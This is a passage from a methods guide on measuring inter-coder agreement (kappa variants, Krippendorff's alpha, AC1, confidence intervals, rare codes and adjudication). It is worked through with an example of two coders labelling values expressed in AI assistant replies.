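Fleiss' kappa is misleadingly named, because it extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Fleiss pooled all the coders' votes to calculate chance agreement, and with two coders his coefficient reduces to pi, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes. A generalisation of Cohen's kappa, with a separate rate for each coder, appeared in 1982. Cemri and colleagues reported a "Cohen's kappa" of 0.88 for three coders of agent failures. Cohen's original formula takes only two coders, so this figure is presumably an average over pairs or one of these extensions.

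Fleiss' kappa depends on how many coders chose each code for a unit, not on which coders chose it. Different people can therefore code different units, as long as every unit gets the same number of labels. Moore and colleagues had three of their seven coders judge each chatbot message, which fits this design.

Some researchers instead calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of coders and report the average. Artstein and Poesio prefer a coefficient designed for the whole group, but the pairwise values can show whether one coder disagrees with the others more than they disagree with each other. If Ruth and Owen have a kappa of 0.80 with each other but each have only 0.50 with a third coder, the third coder probably understood the codebook differently. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), which presents a sarcasm dataset in an African language, reports all three pairwise kappas, their average, and Fleiss' kappa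 for the whole group.

### Ordered scales and partial disagreement

The coefficients so far treat every disagreement as equally serious, which doesn't suit an ordered scale such as ratings of caution. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version of kappa that gives each kind of disagreement its own weight.

Ruth and Owen rate the caution in 100 replies as 0 (none), 1 (some) or 2 (the main message).

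| | Owen: 0 | Owen: 1 | Owen: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: 0 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Ruth: 1 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 30 |
| Ruth: 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The coders agree on 64 of the 100 replies. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so ordinary kappa is 0.26/0.62 = 0.42. But in 32 of the 36 disagreements, their ratings differ by only one step.

Weighted kappa has the same form as alpha, 1 − D_o/D_e, but its chance term comes from how often each coder used each category, not from the pooled labels. With linear weights, a two-step disagreement counts as 1 and a one-step disagreement as 0.5. The coders were one step apart on 32 of the 100 replies and two steps apart on 4, so the observed disagreement is (32 × 0.5 + 4 × 1)/100 = 0.20. By chance, they would be one step apart on 42 replies and two steps apart on 20, so the expected disagreement is (42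 × 0.5 + 20 × 1)/100 = 0.41. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.41 = 0.51.

Many researchers use quadratic weights instead, which square the distance. A one-step disagreement then counts a quarter as much as a two-step one, and weighted kappa becomes 1 − 0.12/0.305 = 0.61.

The same 100 pairs of ratings produced 0.42, 0.51 and 0.61. A published weighted kappa means little without its weights, and the researcher should choose them before seeing the labels. Weights can also help with unordered codes when some are closer in meaning than others. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which an utterance is a statement, a request for information, or a "check", which falls somewhere between the two. They count confusing a check with either of the others as half a disagreement.

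### Alpha with other scales and missing labels

Alpha accounts for degrees of disagreement with a distance function, which assigns a distance to each pair of labels. Identical labels always have a distance of 0. The other distances depend on what the labels mean, and the researcher can change them without changing the rest of the formula. Krippendorff shows the effect of changing them on a single dataset, in which four coders labeled 12 units from 1 to 5.

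| Type of scale | Distance between two labels | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal: labels are names | 1 if they differ | 0.743 |
| Ordinal: labels are ranks | Number of labels assigned from one rank to the other, counting half of those at each end, squared | 0.815 |
| Interval: steps are equal | Difference, squared | 0.849 |
| Ratio: the scale also has a true zero | Difference divided by the sum, squared | 0.797 |

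The ordinal rule doesn't assume that all steps between ranks are the same size. In Krippendorff's data, coders used rank 1 for 9 labels, rank 2 for 13 and rank 3 for 10. The distance between ranks 1 and 3 is the square of half the labels at each of those ranks plus all the labels at rank 2, or (4.5 + 13 + 5)² = 22.5². If nobody had used rank 2, ranks 1 and 3 would be much closer.

The interval value is the highest, but the ordinal rule suits Ruth and Owen's caution ratings better, whatever value it gives. The ratings are ordered, but the step from "none" to "some" may not be the same size as the step from "some" to "the main message".

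Krippendorff also defines a distance for circular scales, which a researcher could apply to Schwartz's ten values. If the values are evenly spaced, neighbours such as benevolence and universalism are about 0.10 apart, and opposites are 1 apart. Ruth and Owen's original disagreement about the repair-shop reply, between self-direction and security, would count as a full disagreement because those values are opposite each other, five steps apart on the circle. The researcher would have to defend the even spacing, since the order of the values doesn't establish it.

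Alpha also works when some labels are missing, which often happens when coders divide a large sample or skip units. In the earlier example of four replies and three coders, alpha for the complete votes is 0.39, a little above Fleiss' kappa of 0.33 because the sample is so small. If one of the coders who voted no on the fourth reply had never labelled it, eleven votes would remain, six yes and five no, and the fourth reply would have one yes and one no.

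The observed disagreement, D_o, is the average share of label pairs that disagree on each reply, weighted by the reply's number of labels. The shares are 0, 2/3, 0 and 1, and the weights are 3, 3, 3 and 2, so D_o is (0 + 2 + 0 + 2)/11 = 0.364. The disagreement expected by chance, D_e, is 2 × 6 × 5 / (11 × 10) = 0.545. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.364/0.545 = 0.33.

Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for every reply, so the researcher would have to drop the fourth reply, which is missing a label. The coefficient would then rise from 0.33 to 0.55, because the dropped reply is one of the two on which the coders disagreed. Alpha drops only replies with fewer than two labels, since a single label can't be compared with another.

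Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested this on a larger scale by deleting labels at random from simulated data. With half the labels gone, alpha was still within 1% of the true value on average in all three scenarios, while Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20%. But real coders may skip the replies they find hardest, rather than skipping at random. Alpha can't correct for that, because the skipped labels would probably have contained much of the disagreement.

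Because alpha can be calculated even when there are gaps in the coding, it also makes it easier to combine different kinds of coders. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds an LLM coder to a group of human coders and calculates alpha for the whole group.

### How uncertain is the result?

Ruth and Owen's kappa of 0.625 comes from one sample, and another 200 replies would have given a somewhat different value. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies between samples. For Cohen's kappa, a simple approximation is:

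standard error = √(p_o × (1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e) = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) / 0.40 = 0.063

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 0.50 to 0.75. The approximation treats chance agreement as known exactly, although it is estimated from the same 200 replies. Accounting for that uncertainty changes the standard error only slightly here, to 0.062.

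The interval for kappa is wide partly because of the correction for chance. The interval for percent agreement runs only from 0.80 to 0.90, and dividing by 1 − p_e makes it two and a half times as wide. If Ruth and Owen had found the same proportions in 50 replies, the interval for kappa would run from about 0.38 to 0.87, which is compatible with both poor and excellent agreement.

The same approximation can be applied to the voice-assistant study, in which Jayasiriwardene and colleagues raised kappa from 0.32 to 0.71 by revising their codebook. Even if chance agreement was almost zero, which gives the narrowest intervals, the range is about 0.18 to 0.46 for the first round, with about 44 statements, and about 0.52 to 0.90 for the second, with about 22. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

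Some researchers report a significance test showing that kappa is greater than zero. Cohen called this result trivial, because anyone who relies on coded data needs agreement far better than chance. A confidence interval is more useful because it also shows how low the agreement might plausibly be.

The formula above doesn't carry over to every coefficient, and Krippendorff's alpha has no known theoretical distribution from which to derive one. The general method is the bootstrap, which uses the sample itself to imitate the drawing of new samples. For Ruth and Owen it works like this:

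1. Draw 200 replies at random from the 200 they coded, putting each one back after drawing it. Some replies will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep both coders' labels with each reply and calculate the coefficient, including its chance term, for the new sample.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more and sort the results.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

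Zapf and colleagues compared methods for calculating confidence intervals in 81 simulated scenarios with 50 to 200 units, three to ten coders and two to five codes. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of samples. Bootstrap intervals came close to that rate for both alpha and Fleiss' kappa, especially with 200 units. Intervals from the usual formula for Fleiss' kappa contained the true value much less often in most scenarios, and increasing the sample to as many as 1,000 units did not fix this. The formula's standard error is only valid for testing whether the true value is zero.

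Software for alpha may use a different bootstrap. Krippendorff's own version resamples pairs of labels rather than whole units and keeps the expected disagreement fixed. Andrew Hayes built it into widely used macros for the statistics programs SPSS and SAS. In simulations with 100 units, Zapf and colleagues found that this version's 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. The icr package for the programming language R returns results from both versions, according to its documentation on R-universe. A report should therefore name the bootstrap method along with the interval.

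Researchers should resample units that are independent of one another. If Ruth and Owen's 200 replies came from 40 conversations, replies from the same conversation would probably resemble one another, so Ruth and Owen should resample whole conversations. Otherwise the interval will usually be too narrow. Even a correct interval accounts only for chance in which replies were sampled, not for the choice of coders.

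Rarer codes also need larger samples. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's advice that the sample should be large enough for each code to produce at least five agreements by chance. That takes 67 replies at Ruth and Owen's combined rate of 27.5%, and 2,000 for a code that applies to 5% of replies.

### Choosing a coefficient

James sorts the coefficients by type of data, number of coders and tolerance for missing labels. The table below does the same for the designs researchers are likely to use with AI transcripts. The confidence intervals should come from bootstrapping whole units, or whole conversations if the units are not independent.

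| Design | Suitable coefficient | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Two coders, unordered codes, no missing labels | Scott's pi or alpha to test whether others could reproduce the labels; Cohen's kappa to study these two coders | Kappa rises above the others when one coder uses a code much more often |
| Three or more coders, unordered codes, same number of labels per unit | Fleiss' kappa or alpha | One figure can hide a coder who is out of step, so check the pairs |
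| Two coders, ordered scale, no missing labels | Weighted kappa, or alpha with ordinal distance | Fix the weights before coding and report them |
| Three or more coders, ordered or numerical scale | Alpha with the matching distance | Choose the distance by what the labels mean, not by which value is highest |
| Any number of coders, some labels missing | Alpha | Each unit needs at least two labels, and coders must not have skipped the hard ones |
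| Several codes allowed per unit | A separate yes-or-no coefficient for each code | Publish every value, because an average can hide a weak code |

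## Why can coders agree on 95% of cases and still score a low kappa?

Ruth and Owen's codebook also has a code for respect for tradition, which applies when a reply urges the user to honour a family or religious custom. Assistants seldom do this when they advise people about work, money or health. For the same 200 replies, the coders' labels are:

| | Owen: yes | Owen: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
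| Ruth: yes | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Ruth: no | 5 | 188 | 193 |
| Total | 7 | 193 | 200 |

Ruth and Owen agree on 190 of the 200 replies, or 95%, which is ten percentage points more than for autonomy. But kappa is only 0.26, compared with 0.625 for autonomy. Each coder said yes to 3.5% of the replies, so chance agreement is 0.035² + 0.965² = 0.932, nearly all of it on replies that neither marked. If each coder had marked seven replies at random, they would have disagreed on 13.5 replies on average. They actually disagreed on 10, only 26% fewer than expected by chance.

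### Five figures from one table

Positive agreement leaves out the 188 replies that neither coder marked. Ruth and Owen assigned 14 yes labels between them, and for 4 of them the other coder also said yes, so positive agreement is 4/14 = 0.29. If Ruth marked a reply, there is a 29% chance that Owen did too.

For a yes-or-no code, prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is the same as the older coefficient S. Both fix chance agreement at 0.50, so they depend only on percent agreement. At 95% agreement, the result is (0.95 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.90.

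In *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), Kilem Gwet presented the coefficient AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa and pi. For a yes-or-no code, its chance term is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of all labels that are yes. Here the term is 0.068, so AC1 is (0.95 − 0.068)/(1 − 0.068) = 0.95. The term is largest, at 0.50, when half the labels are yes. As a code becomes rarer, the term shrinks towards zero, while kappa's chance term grows towards 1.

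| Figure | Question it answers | Ruth and Owen | Average for two coders who each mark seven replies at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | On what share of replies did the labels match? | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Positive agreement | How often did a yes from one coder meet a yes from the other? | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Cohen's kappa | How much of the disagreement expected at these rates of yes and no did the coders avoid? | 0.26 | 0 |
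| PABAK | How much did they avoid, if chance means tossing a coin for each reply? | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| AC1 | How much did they avoid, if chance agreement is small whenever almost all labels are the same? | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Coders who marked replies at random, without reading them, would average an AC1 of 0.93, so Ruth and Owen's 0.95 is little evidence that they can recognise tradition. The two replies they both marked are better evidence, because random marking would produce an average of only 0.25 replies marked by both coders.

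### Paradox or correct result?

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and the name is still used. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* illustrates it with two examiners who gave yes-or-no ratings of 60 eyes and agreed on 53. Both said yes to 52 eyes and no to one, and kappa was 0.18. When the article changes the agreements to 27 shared yeses and 26 shared noes, with the same number of disagreements, kappa rises to 0.77.

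Critics blame these low scores on kappa's model of chance agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* sets out their objection that the model treats coders as if they always guessed. If nearly every eye has the sign, skilled examiners will nearly always say yes, and the formula counts most of their agreement as luck. Gwet argues that chance agreement should never exceed 0.50. His AC1 coefficient keeps its estimate within that limit, which kappa's can exceed. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, which he co-wrote, reports on four pairs of raters who agreed on 88% to 100% of their judgements about schizoid personality disorder. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1, and the corresponding AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.

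The argument for kappa is that a score of zero has a clear meaning. It means the coders agreed no more often than they would have by ignoring the text and assigning labels at their usual rates. *Multi-Label Agreement* simulated such coders, who chose labels independently and said yes 20% of the time. A pooled version of kappa averaged about zero, as it should, while PABAK averaged 0.36 and AC1 0.53. The paper does not treat this as a flaw in AC1, since each coefficient has its own baseline. But it cites an argument by Werner Vach and Oke Gerke that AC1 measures something different from kappa rather than correcting it.

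Much of the dispute is about whether a coefficient should measure the coders' skill or the quality of their labels. Suppose that two coders each judge 95% of replies correctly, whether or not the value is present, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.81 for a value present in half the replies and 0.25 for a value present in 2%. Critics of kappa object to this difference because the coders are equally skilled in both cases. But the labels for the rare value are much worse. In 200 replies with four real cases, each coder would on average find 3.8 of them and mark 9.8 other replies by mistake, so about 72% of the yes labels would be wrong. AC1 for those labels would still be 0.89.

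The low kappa is the more useful figure for a researcher who wants to count or read the replies that express a rare value. AC1 makes more sense when confirming that something is absent matters as much as finding it. *Multi-Label Agreement* gives the example of aircraft engineers working through a checklist of possible defects, where most boxes should stay empty.

Some of the low coefficients that people blame on chance correction reflect real coding problems. *Exposía* (2026), a paper on assessing students' research proposals, discusses criteria with low or negative coefficients despite high raw agreement. For one criterion, all the disagreements came from a single rater who had not applied the intended check. For another, groups of raters gave the rare low mark to different proposals.

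Kappa stops being informative when a coder never varies. If Owen never used the tradition code, kappa would be 0 however rarely Ruth used it. If neither used it, the formula would divide zero by zero. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0 for one item on which the raters matched in 13 of 14 cases and for another on which they matched in all 14. The second zero can't be right, because under complete agreement kappa is either 1 or, if every score is the same, undefined. *Whose Safety?* (2026) correctly reports kappa as undefined when every score is the same, and gives percent agreement and AC1.

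Coder bias, where one coder uses a code more often than the other, can be hard to see in any of these figures. Suppose Ruth and Owen still disagree about ten replies, but Ruth says yes to all ten, so she now has 12 yeses and Owen has 2. Kappa rises slightly, to 0.27, and the other four figures stay the same. Yet Ruth would report that 6% of the replies respect tradition, and Owen would report 1%. A reader could see this difference only in the table of counts.

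### Why multi-label coding makes this worse

Most values are absent from most replies. If a conversation expresses about four values, the average in Huang and colleagues' data, a coder with a codebook of 50 values leaves about 46 blank. Two coders who each choose four values and have none in common still agree that the other 42 are absent, which is 84% agreement.

*Multi-Label Agreement* works through an example in which three coders looked for 31 kinds of bias in four sentences from news articles. They never used 20 of the 31 codes. The paper calculates agreement with the full list and again without the unused codes:

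| Codes included | Percent agreement | AC1 | PABAK | Pooled kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 0.914 | 0.903 | 0.828 | 0.232 |
| The 11 that coders used | 0.758 | 0.646 | 0.515 | 0.232 |

Unused codes therefore inflate AC1 and PABAK, as they do S. The paper does not recommend always dropping unused codes, because agreement that a code is absent can be meaningful if the coders looked for it. The researcher has to settle the list of codes before coding starts and report whether the coders considered every one.

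This padding doesn't inflate pooled kappa, but pooled kappa can hide a failure on a rare code. It averages the kappas for the separate codes, weighting each in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the code's rate of yes labels. A code with a 30% rate counts about 11 times as much as one with a 2% rate. Ruth and Owen could have a respectable overall figure while almost never agreeing on where the tradition code applies. *Measuring agreement among several raters*, which extends Fleiss' kappa to units with several categories, recommends checking each category's kappa for the same reason.

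### Comparing whole sets of codes

Researchers can use Jaccard overlap to measure how well coders agree about all the values in a reply taken together. It is the number of codes both coders assigned divided by the number at least one assigned, so codes that neither assigned don't count. Suppose Ruth gives the repair-shop reply three codes (autonomy, financial caution and personal fulfilment) and Owen gives it only autonomy and financial caution. They share two of three codes, so the overlap is 2/3 = 0.67 and the Jaccard distance is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. If they compared all 50 codes one by one, they would differ on only one, and the distance would be 1/50 = 0.02.

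Rebecca Passonneau's MASI (measuring agreement on set-valued items) multiplies Jaccard overlap by a factor that depends on how the two sets differ. The usual factors are 1 for identical sets, 2/3 when one set contains the other, 1/3 when the sets overlap but each has a code the other lacks, and 0 when they share no codes. Owen's set lies inside Ruth's, so MASI similarity is 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44 and the distance is 0.56. The factor penalizes an omission less than a disagreement in both directions.

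A researcher can use either distance in Krippendorff's alpha. If the coders' sets for the same reply were 0.33 apart on average, and sets drawn from the whole sample were 0.80 apart, alpha would be 1 − 0.33/0.80 = 0.59. Average overlap alone does not correct for chance. For example, *Multi-Label Agreement* simulated coders who assigned each code independently 80% of the time, and their average MASI similarity was 0.79. The researcher also has to decide beforehand how to treat replies that neither coder gave any code, because their Jaccard overlap is zero divided by zero. Most researchers would count two empty sets as agreement.

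### How high is high enough?

Researchers often describe kappa with labels that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977: slight up to 0.20, fair to 0.40, moderate to 0.60, substantial to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. On this scale, Ruth and Owen's agreement is fair for tradition and substantial for autonomy. Krippendorff set stricter levels for alpha, advising researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. These levels began as a working rule in a 1969 study of television violence he collaborated on.

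Neither set of levels was calculated from the damage that unreliable labels do. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged theirs were arbitrary. The coders who are right 95% of the time would drop from "almost perfect" to "fair" just by coding a rare value instead of a common one. James describes a proposal to replace universal cutoffs, which can be too rigid for subjective tasks, with benchmarks based on replication.

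Landis and Koch's bands make even less sense for coefficients other than kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* uses them to label one pair of raters' agreement moderate by kappa and substantial by AC1. But AC1 is usually higher than kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls the bands inappropriate for AC1.

A few labels can also decide whether a prompt passes a fixed kappa threshold. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score interviews with mathematics teachers from 0 to 2 on four themes. Before the main evaluation, a prompt had to reach a kappa above 0.61 against the consensus of two human experts on five interviews, or 20 scores in all. Four prompts matched the experts on 18 scores and passed with a kappa of 0.74, while another matched on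 16 and failed with 0.55.

The required level of agreement should depend on how the researcher will use the labels. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* observes that agreement considered good in psychology might be unacceptable in forensic work. A kappa of 0.40 can be enough in a pilot, where the aim is to find codebook entries that need rewriting. If a person will check every reply that the coders mark, false alarms only waste time, but missed cases still matter. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 to measure agreement between models that select papers for a review, and separately reports the relevant papers that each model missed, because those errors are the more serious ones.

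Comparing AI models requires more accurate labels than a pilot does. Suppose one model expresses tradition in 2% of its replies and another in 4%. A coder who is right 95% of the time would report 6.8% and 8.6%, so the second rate would look only about a quarter higher instead of twice as high. If a claim is about a particular reply, such as that a chatbot encouraged violence, someone should check the reply itself, because average agreement doesn't show whether that reply was labeled correctly.

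### How many replies to double-code

A value present in 2% of replies will turn up about four times in 200 random replies, though most samples that size will contain between one and eight cases. With so few cases, a single label has a large effect on kappa. If Ruth and Owen had agreed on three yeses for tradition instead of two, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would be 0.35. If they had agreed on one, it would be 0.14. A 95% interval around their 0.26 runs from slightly below 0 to nearly 0.6. Similarly, kappa for one of Tang and colleagues' themes rose from 0.20 to 0.49 when mismatches fell from four to two in 60 interviews.

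To collect 50 positives by random sampling, Ruth and Owen would need about 2,500 replies. The choice of 50 is somewhat arbitrary, but it makes the estimate usable. If Owen also marked 35 of 50 replies that Ruth had marked, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 0.57 to 0.83. Krippendorff's rule of five chance agreements per code would require 12,500 replies.

General sample-size tables can be misleading for rare codes. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* uses a published table to conclude that 59 scans are enough to test agreement against a kappa of 0.50 with 90% power. But in a random sample of 59 model replies, a code that applies to 2% of replies would appear about once.

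Enriching the sample with likely positives takes less work. Suppose the collection has grown to 10,000 replies, and a keyword search or an LLM coder flags 400 of them as possible cases of tradition. Ruth and Owen double-code 200 of the flagged replies and 200 of the other 9,600. They shuffle the two groups together so that neither coder knows which group a reply came from.

| | Both yes | Ruth only | Owen only | Both no |
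|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 flagged replies | 80 | 15 | 15 | 90 |
| 200 unflagged replies | 0 | 1 | 1 | 198 |
| Weighted to 10,000 replies | 160 | 78 | 78 | 9,684 |

If Ruth and Owen add the two groups together, kappa is 0.78 and positive agreement is 0.83. But those figures are for a collection in which the coders say yes to 24% of replies. To get figures for the real collection, they have to weight each reply by the number of replies it represents, which is 400/200 = 2 for flagged replies and 9,600/200 = 48 for unflagged ones. Kappa then falls to 0.66 and positive agreement to 0.67. Moore and colleagues' validation sample was also enriched, so their kappas are not estimates for the full logs.

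Reweighting makes kappa sensitive to a few unflagged replies. Two of them account for 96 of the 156 weighted disagreements, and kappa would have been 0.84 if the coders had agreed that neither expressed tradition. Ruth and Owen should therefore code many more unflagged replies. They can't skip them, because flagged replies provide no information about the cases the search missed. For the confidence interval, they should resample within each group and apply the weights each time. *Whose Safety?* also resamples within groups, 2,000 times.

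### What to report

For each code, readers need:

- the table of counts, from which they can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer;
- percent agreement, positive agreement and a chance-corrected coefficient that the researcher chose before seeing the labels;
- a 95% interval for each coefficient, and the method behind it;
- the number of double-coded units, the number of positives among them, and how the researcher sampled and weighted them.

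All of these should come from the labels before adjudication, because settling every disagreement would raise kappa to 1 however good or bad the codebook is. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media commentary, evaluated its models using labels that two coders had settled by consensus. It reports the coders' agreement from before those discussions.

A report that averages kappa across codes should say which codes the average includes. In *Does the TalkMoves Codebook Generalize to One-on-One Tutoring and Multimodal Interaction?*, Focsan, Kamikazi and colleagues (2026) compared a codebook for classroom talk with one that an LLM and people had developed together. Two experienced teachers applied both to about 600 utterances from tutoring sessions. The paper reports an average kappa of 0.74 for the classroom codebook and 0.64 for the newer one. But its per-code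 table shows that the 0.74 leaves out two values of −0.01, while the 0.64 includes three such values. Including the two omitted values lowers the classroom codebook's average to about 0.66, which removes most of its advantage.

The result also depends on the exact formula. For one theme, Tang and colleagues report percent agreement of 0.93, a kappa of 0.20 and an AC1 of 0.97. Ordinary AC1 can't exceed percent agreement on the same judgements, because correcting for chance agreement can only lower the result or leave it unchanged. They don't explain how they calculated AC1. They may have used AC2, a weighted version for ordered scales, described in *PrivDev* (2026), that gives partial credit for near misses. If the coders were one step apart in all four mismatches on this theme, AC2 would be roughly 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the weights.

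The discrepancy also affects the paper's main comparison, in which AC1 rises from 0.58 with the initial prompt to 0.87 with the refined one. Percent agreement rises only from 0.69 to 0.76, and kappa from 0.43 to 0.49, which suggests a much smaller improvement. The first AC1 value is below percent agreement, as ordinary AC1 must be, but the second is above it, so the two may come from different formulas.

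## What should be done when coders disagree?

Ruth and Owen disagreed on 30 of the 200 replies they coded for respect for the user's autonomy. Their kappa of 0.625 already reflects those disagreements and should not change when they resolve them. But they still have to decide how to count those replies. Adjudication turns conflicting labels into one final label, and the best procedure depends on why the coders disagreed.

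### Why coders disagree

Ruth and Owen each reread the 30 replies alone, label them again and copy out the words that decided the matter. Then they compare notes. Suppose the disagreements have these causes:

| Cause | Replies | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | 9 | A long reply about pensions ends with "it's your call", and Owen missed the last line. | Correct the label. |
| An unclear rule | 11 | "Take the job, unless the commute would bother you." The codebook entry doesn't cover advice that depends on the user's preferences. | Write a ruling, apply it to every reply and test it on new ones. |
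| Missing context | 4 | "Then go ahead." This counts if the assistant had advised against the plan, but Owen's file left out the earlier messages. | Give both coders the same messages and have them label the reply again separately. |
| Two readings | 6 | "Only you know whether you could live with that." The assistant may be handing over the decision or hinting that the plan is a bad one. | Keep both labels, or apply a tie-break rule chosen beforehand. |

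If Owen changes his label when he rereads a reply alone, he probably made a slip the first time. If he changes it only after hearing Ruth's argument, he may have given way to her, so the coders reread alone before they discuss. The other 170 replies may also contain slips. Ruth and Owen found these nine only because the other coder had not made the same mistake. Where both missed the last line of a long reply, their labels match, so nobody will check that reply again.

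A new ruling can also change labels that already match, because Ruth and Owen may have treated some conditional advice alike by chance. Like any change to the codebook, the ruling needs to be tested on new replies. In *What do you say?*, Ocumpaugh, Wei and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure with interviews of children at a science camp. Two coders judged whether each question asked the child to describe a thought process or strategy, and their kappa was only 0.25. They discussed their differences, coded a new subset and reached 0.78.

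Coders sometimes need context from outside the transcript. *MonitrLLM* (2026) examined 194 reports from 25 college students on their use of language models. Before reading a conversation, both coders read the student's statement of purpose and notes on the outcome, so they judged the conversation by what that student had wanted. This order suits codes about success, but it could mislead coders who are judging expressed values, because a coder who knows that the user was delighted may read the model's reply more generously.

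Rereading won't settle the six replies that can be read two ways. A rule such as "when in doubt, say no" would make the labels match, but the agreement would come from the rule, not the text, so Ruth and Owen should report how many replies the rule decided. Six replies are 3% of the sample, so the choice of rule can change their result by at most three percentage points.

### Discussion, a third coder or a vote

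Many teams discuss each disagreement until everyone accepts one label. The two coders in *MonitrLLM* first worked independently and calculated percent agreement, then used specific passages and outcome notes to argue for their labels. No case took more than two rounds. Discussion exposes mistakes and missing codebook rules because each coder has to point to the text that supports a label.

A coder can win a discussion through rank. If Ruth supervises Owen's thesis, he has reasons to give way that have nothing to do with the reply they are coding. They can check for this by counting how often each coder's original label was kept. If Ruth's was kept in 27 of 30 disagreements, her rank may have influenced the outcome, although she may also have been right more often. It helps if the junior coder speaks first, or if an outsider decides the cases that remain unresolved after both coders have written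 down their reasons. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* recommends that teams set up a process for resolving disagreements and an audit trail for codebook changes.

Researchers can also have LLM coders debate their labels. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) found that open conflict between LLM coders can be a sign of accurate coding. However, the debates included none of the clarifying or probing questions that human coders use to test each other's arguments.

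A third coder can settle disagreements without a meeting. For a yes-or-no code, a third label always breaks the tie. With a long list of codes and one label per reply, the third coder may choose a code that neither Ruth nor Owen chose. Ruth and Owen should hide their own labels and mix in some replies on which they agreed. If the third coder gets only the disputed replies, they know that every reply is a hard one, and nobody learns whether an outsider would reject some of the labels on which Ruth and Owen agreed.

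If three or more coders label everything, the team can take a majority vote, which is quick and gives a senior coder no extra influence. The team still has to choose the threshold. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026), a study of how 60 language models respond to insistent users, counts a code if at least three of six LLM coders mark it, so a tie means yes. Ocumpaugh and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times on the same material and took the majority label. This removes some random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct mistakes the model makes every time.

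### Weighting coders by accuracy

Majority voting also gives a careless coder as much influence as a careful one. If one coder who is right 90% of the time says that a reply respects autonomy, and two coders who are each right 60% of the time say that it doesn't, the majority label is "no".

If the true answer is yes, the first coder is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the true answer is no, the first coder is wrong and the other two are right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand and the coders make their errors independently, the probability of yes is:

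0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

The weighted label is therefore yes. The label also depends on how common the code is. At Ruth and Owen's combined rate of 27.5%, the same three votes give a probability of 0.60. For a value that appears in 2% of replies, they give 0.08, because a false positive from one good coder is then more likely than a real case.

In practice, nobody knows the coders' accuracies in advance. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates them from the labels alone:

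1. Start with the majority label for each reply.
2. Treat those labels as true, and calculate how common yes is and how often each coder gets a true yes and a true no right.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of yes for each reply, as above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

The method estimates a separate error rate for each true label, so it can distinguish a generous coder from a strict one. But it needs at least three coders for a yes-or-no code. Ruth and Owen's table of counts contains only three independent numbers, and the method would have to estimate five: the rate of yes and two error rates for each coder.

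The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every reply has one true label, so when a reply can reasonably be read two ways, it treats one reading as a mistake. It also assumes that coders are as accurate on hard replies as on easy ones, and that their errors are independent. The worst failures can occur when errors are not independent. Suppose the two 60% coders learned from the same misleading example and now always give the same answer, right or wrong. They win every majority vote, so the procedure rates both as perfect. The 90% coder matches them only when all three are right or all three are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of cases. The procedure therefore rates the best coder as the worst, and repeating the steps doesn't correct this. To detect the problem, the team needs a sample of labels from someone who did not share the training.

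### Agreement after adjudication

Once Ruth and Owen have settled all 30 disagreements, their labels match perfectly, but they would also match if Owen had deferred to Ruth every time. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, distinguish agreement, which coders reach by reconciling their differences, from reliability, which they show by independently applying the same code. A team that has built its codebook by consensus still needs new units to measure reliability, as Virginia Tech's *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* points out.

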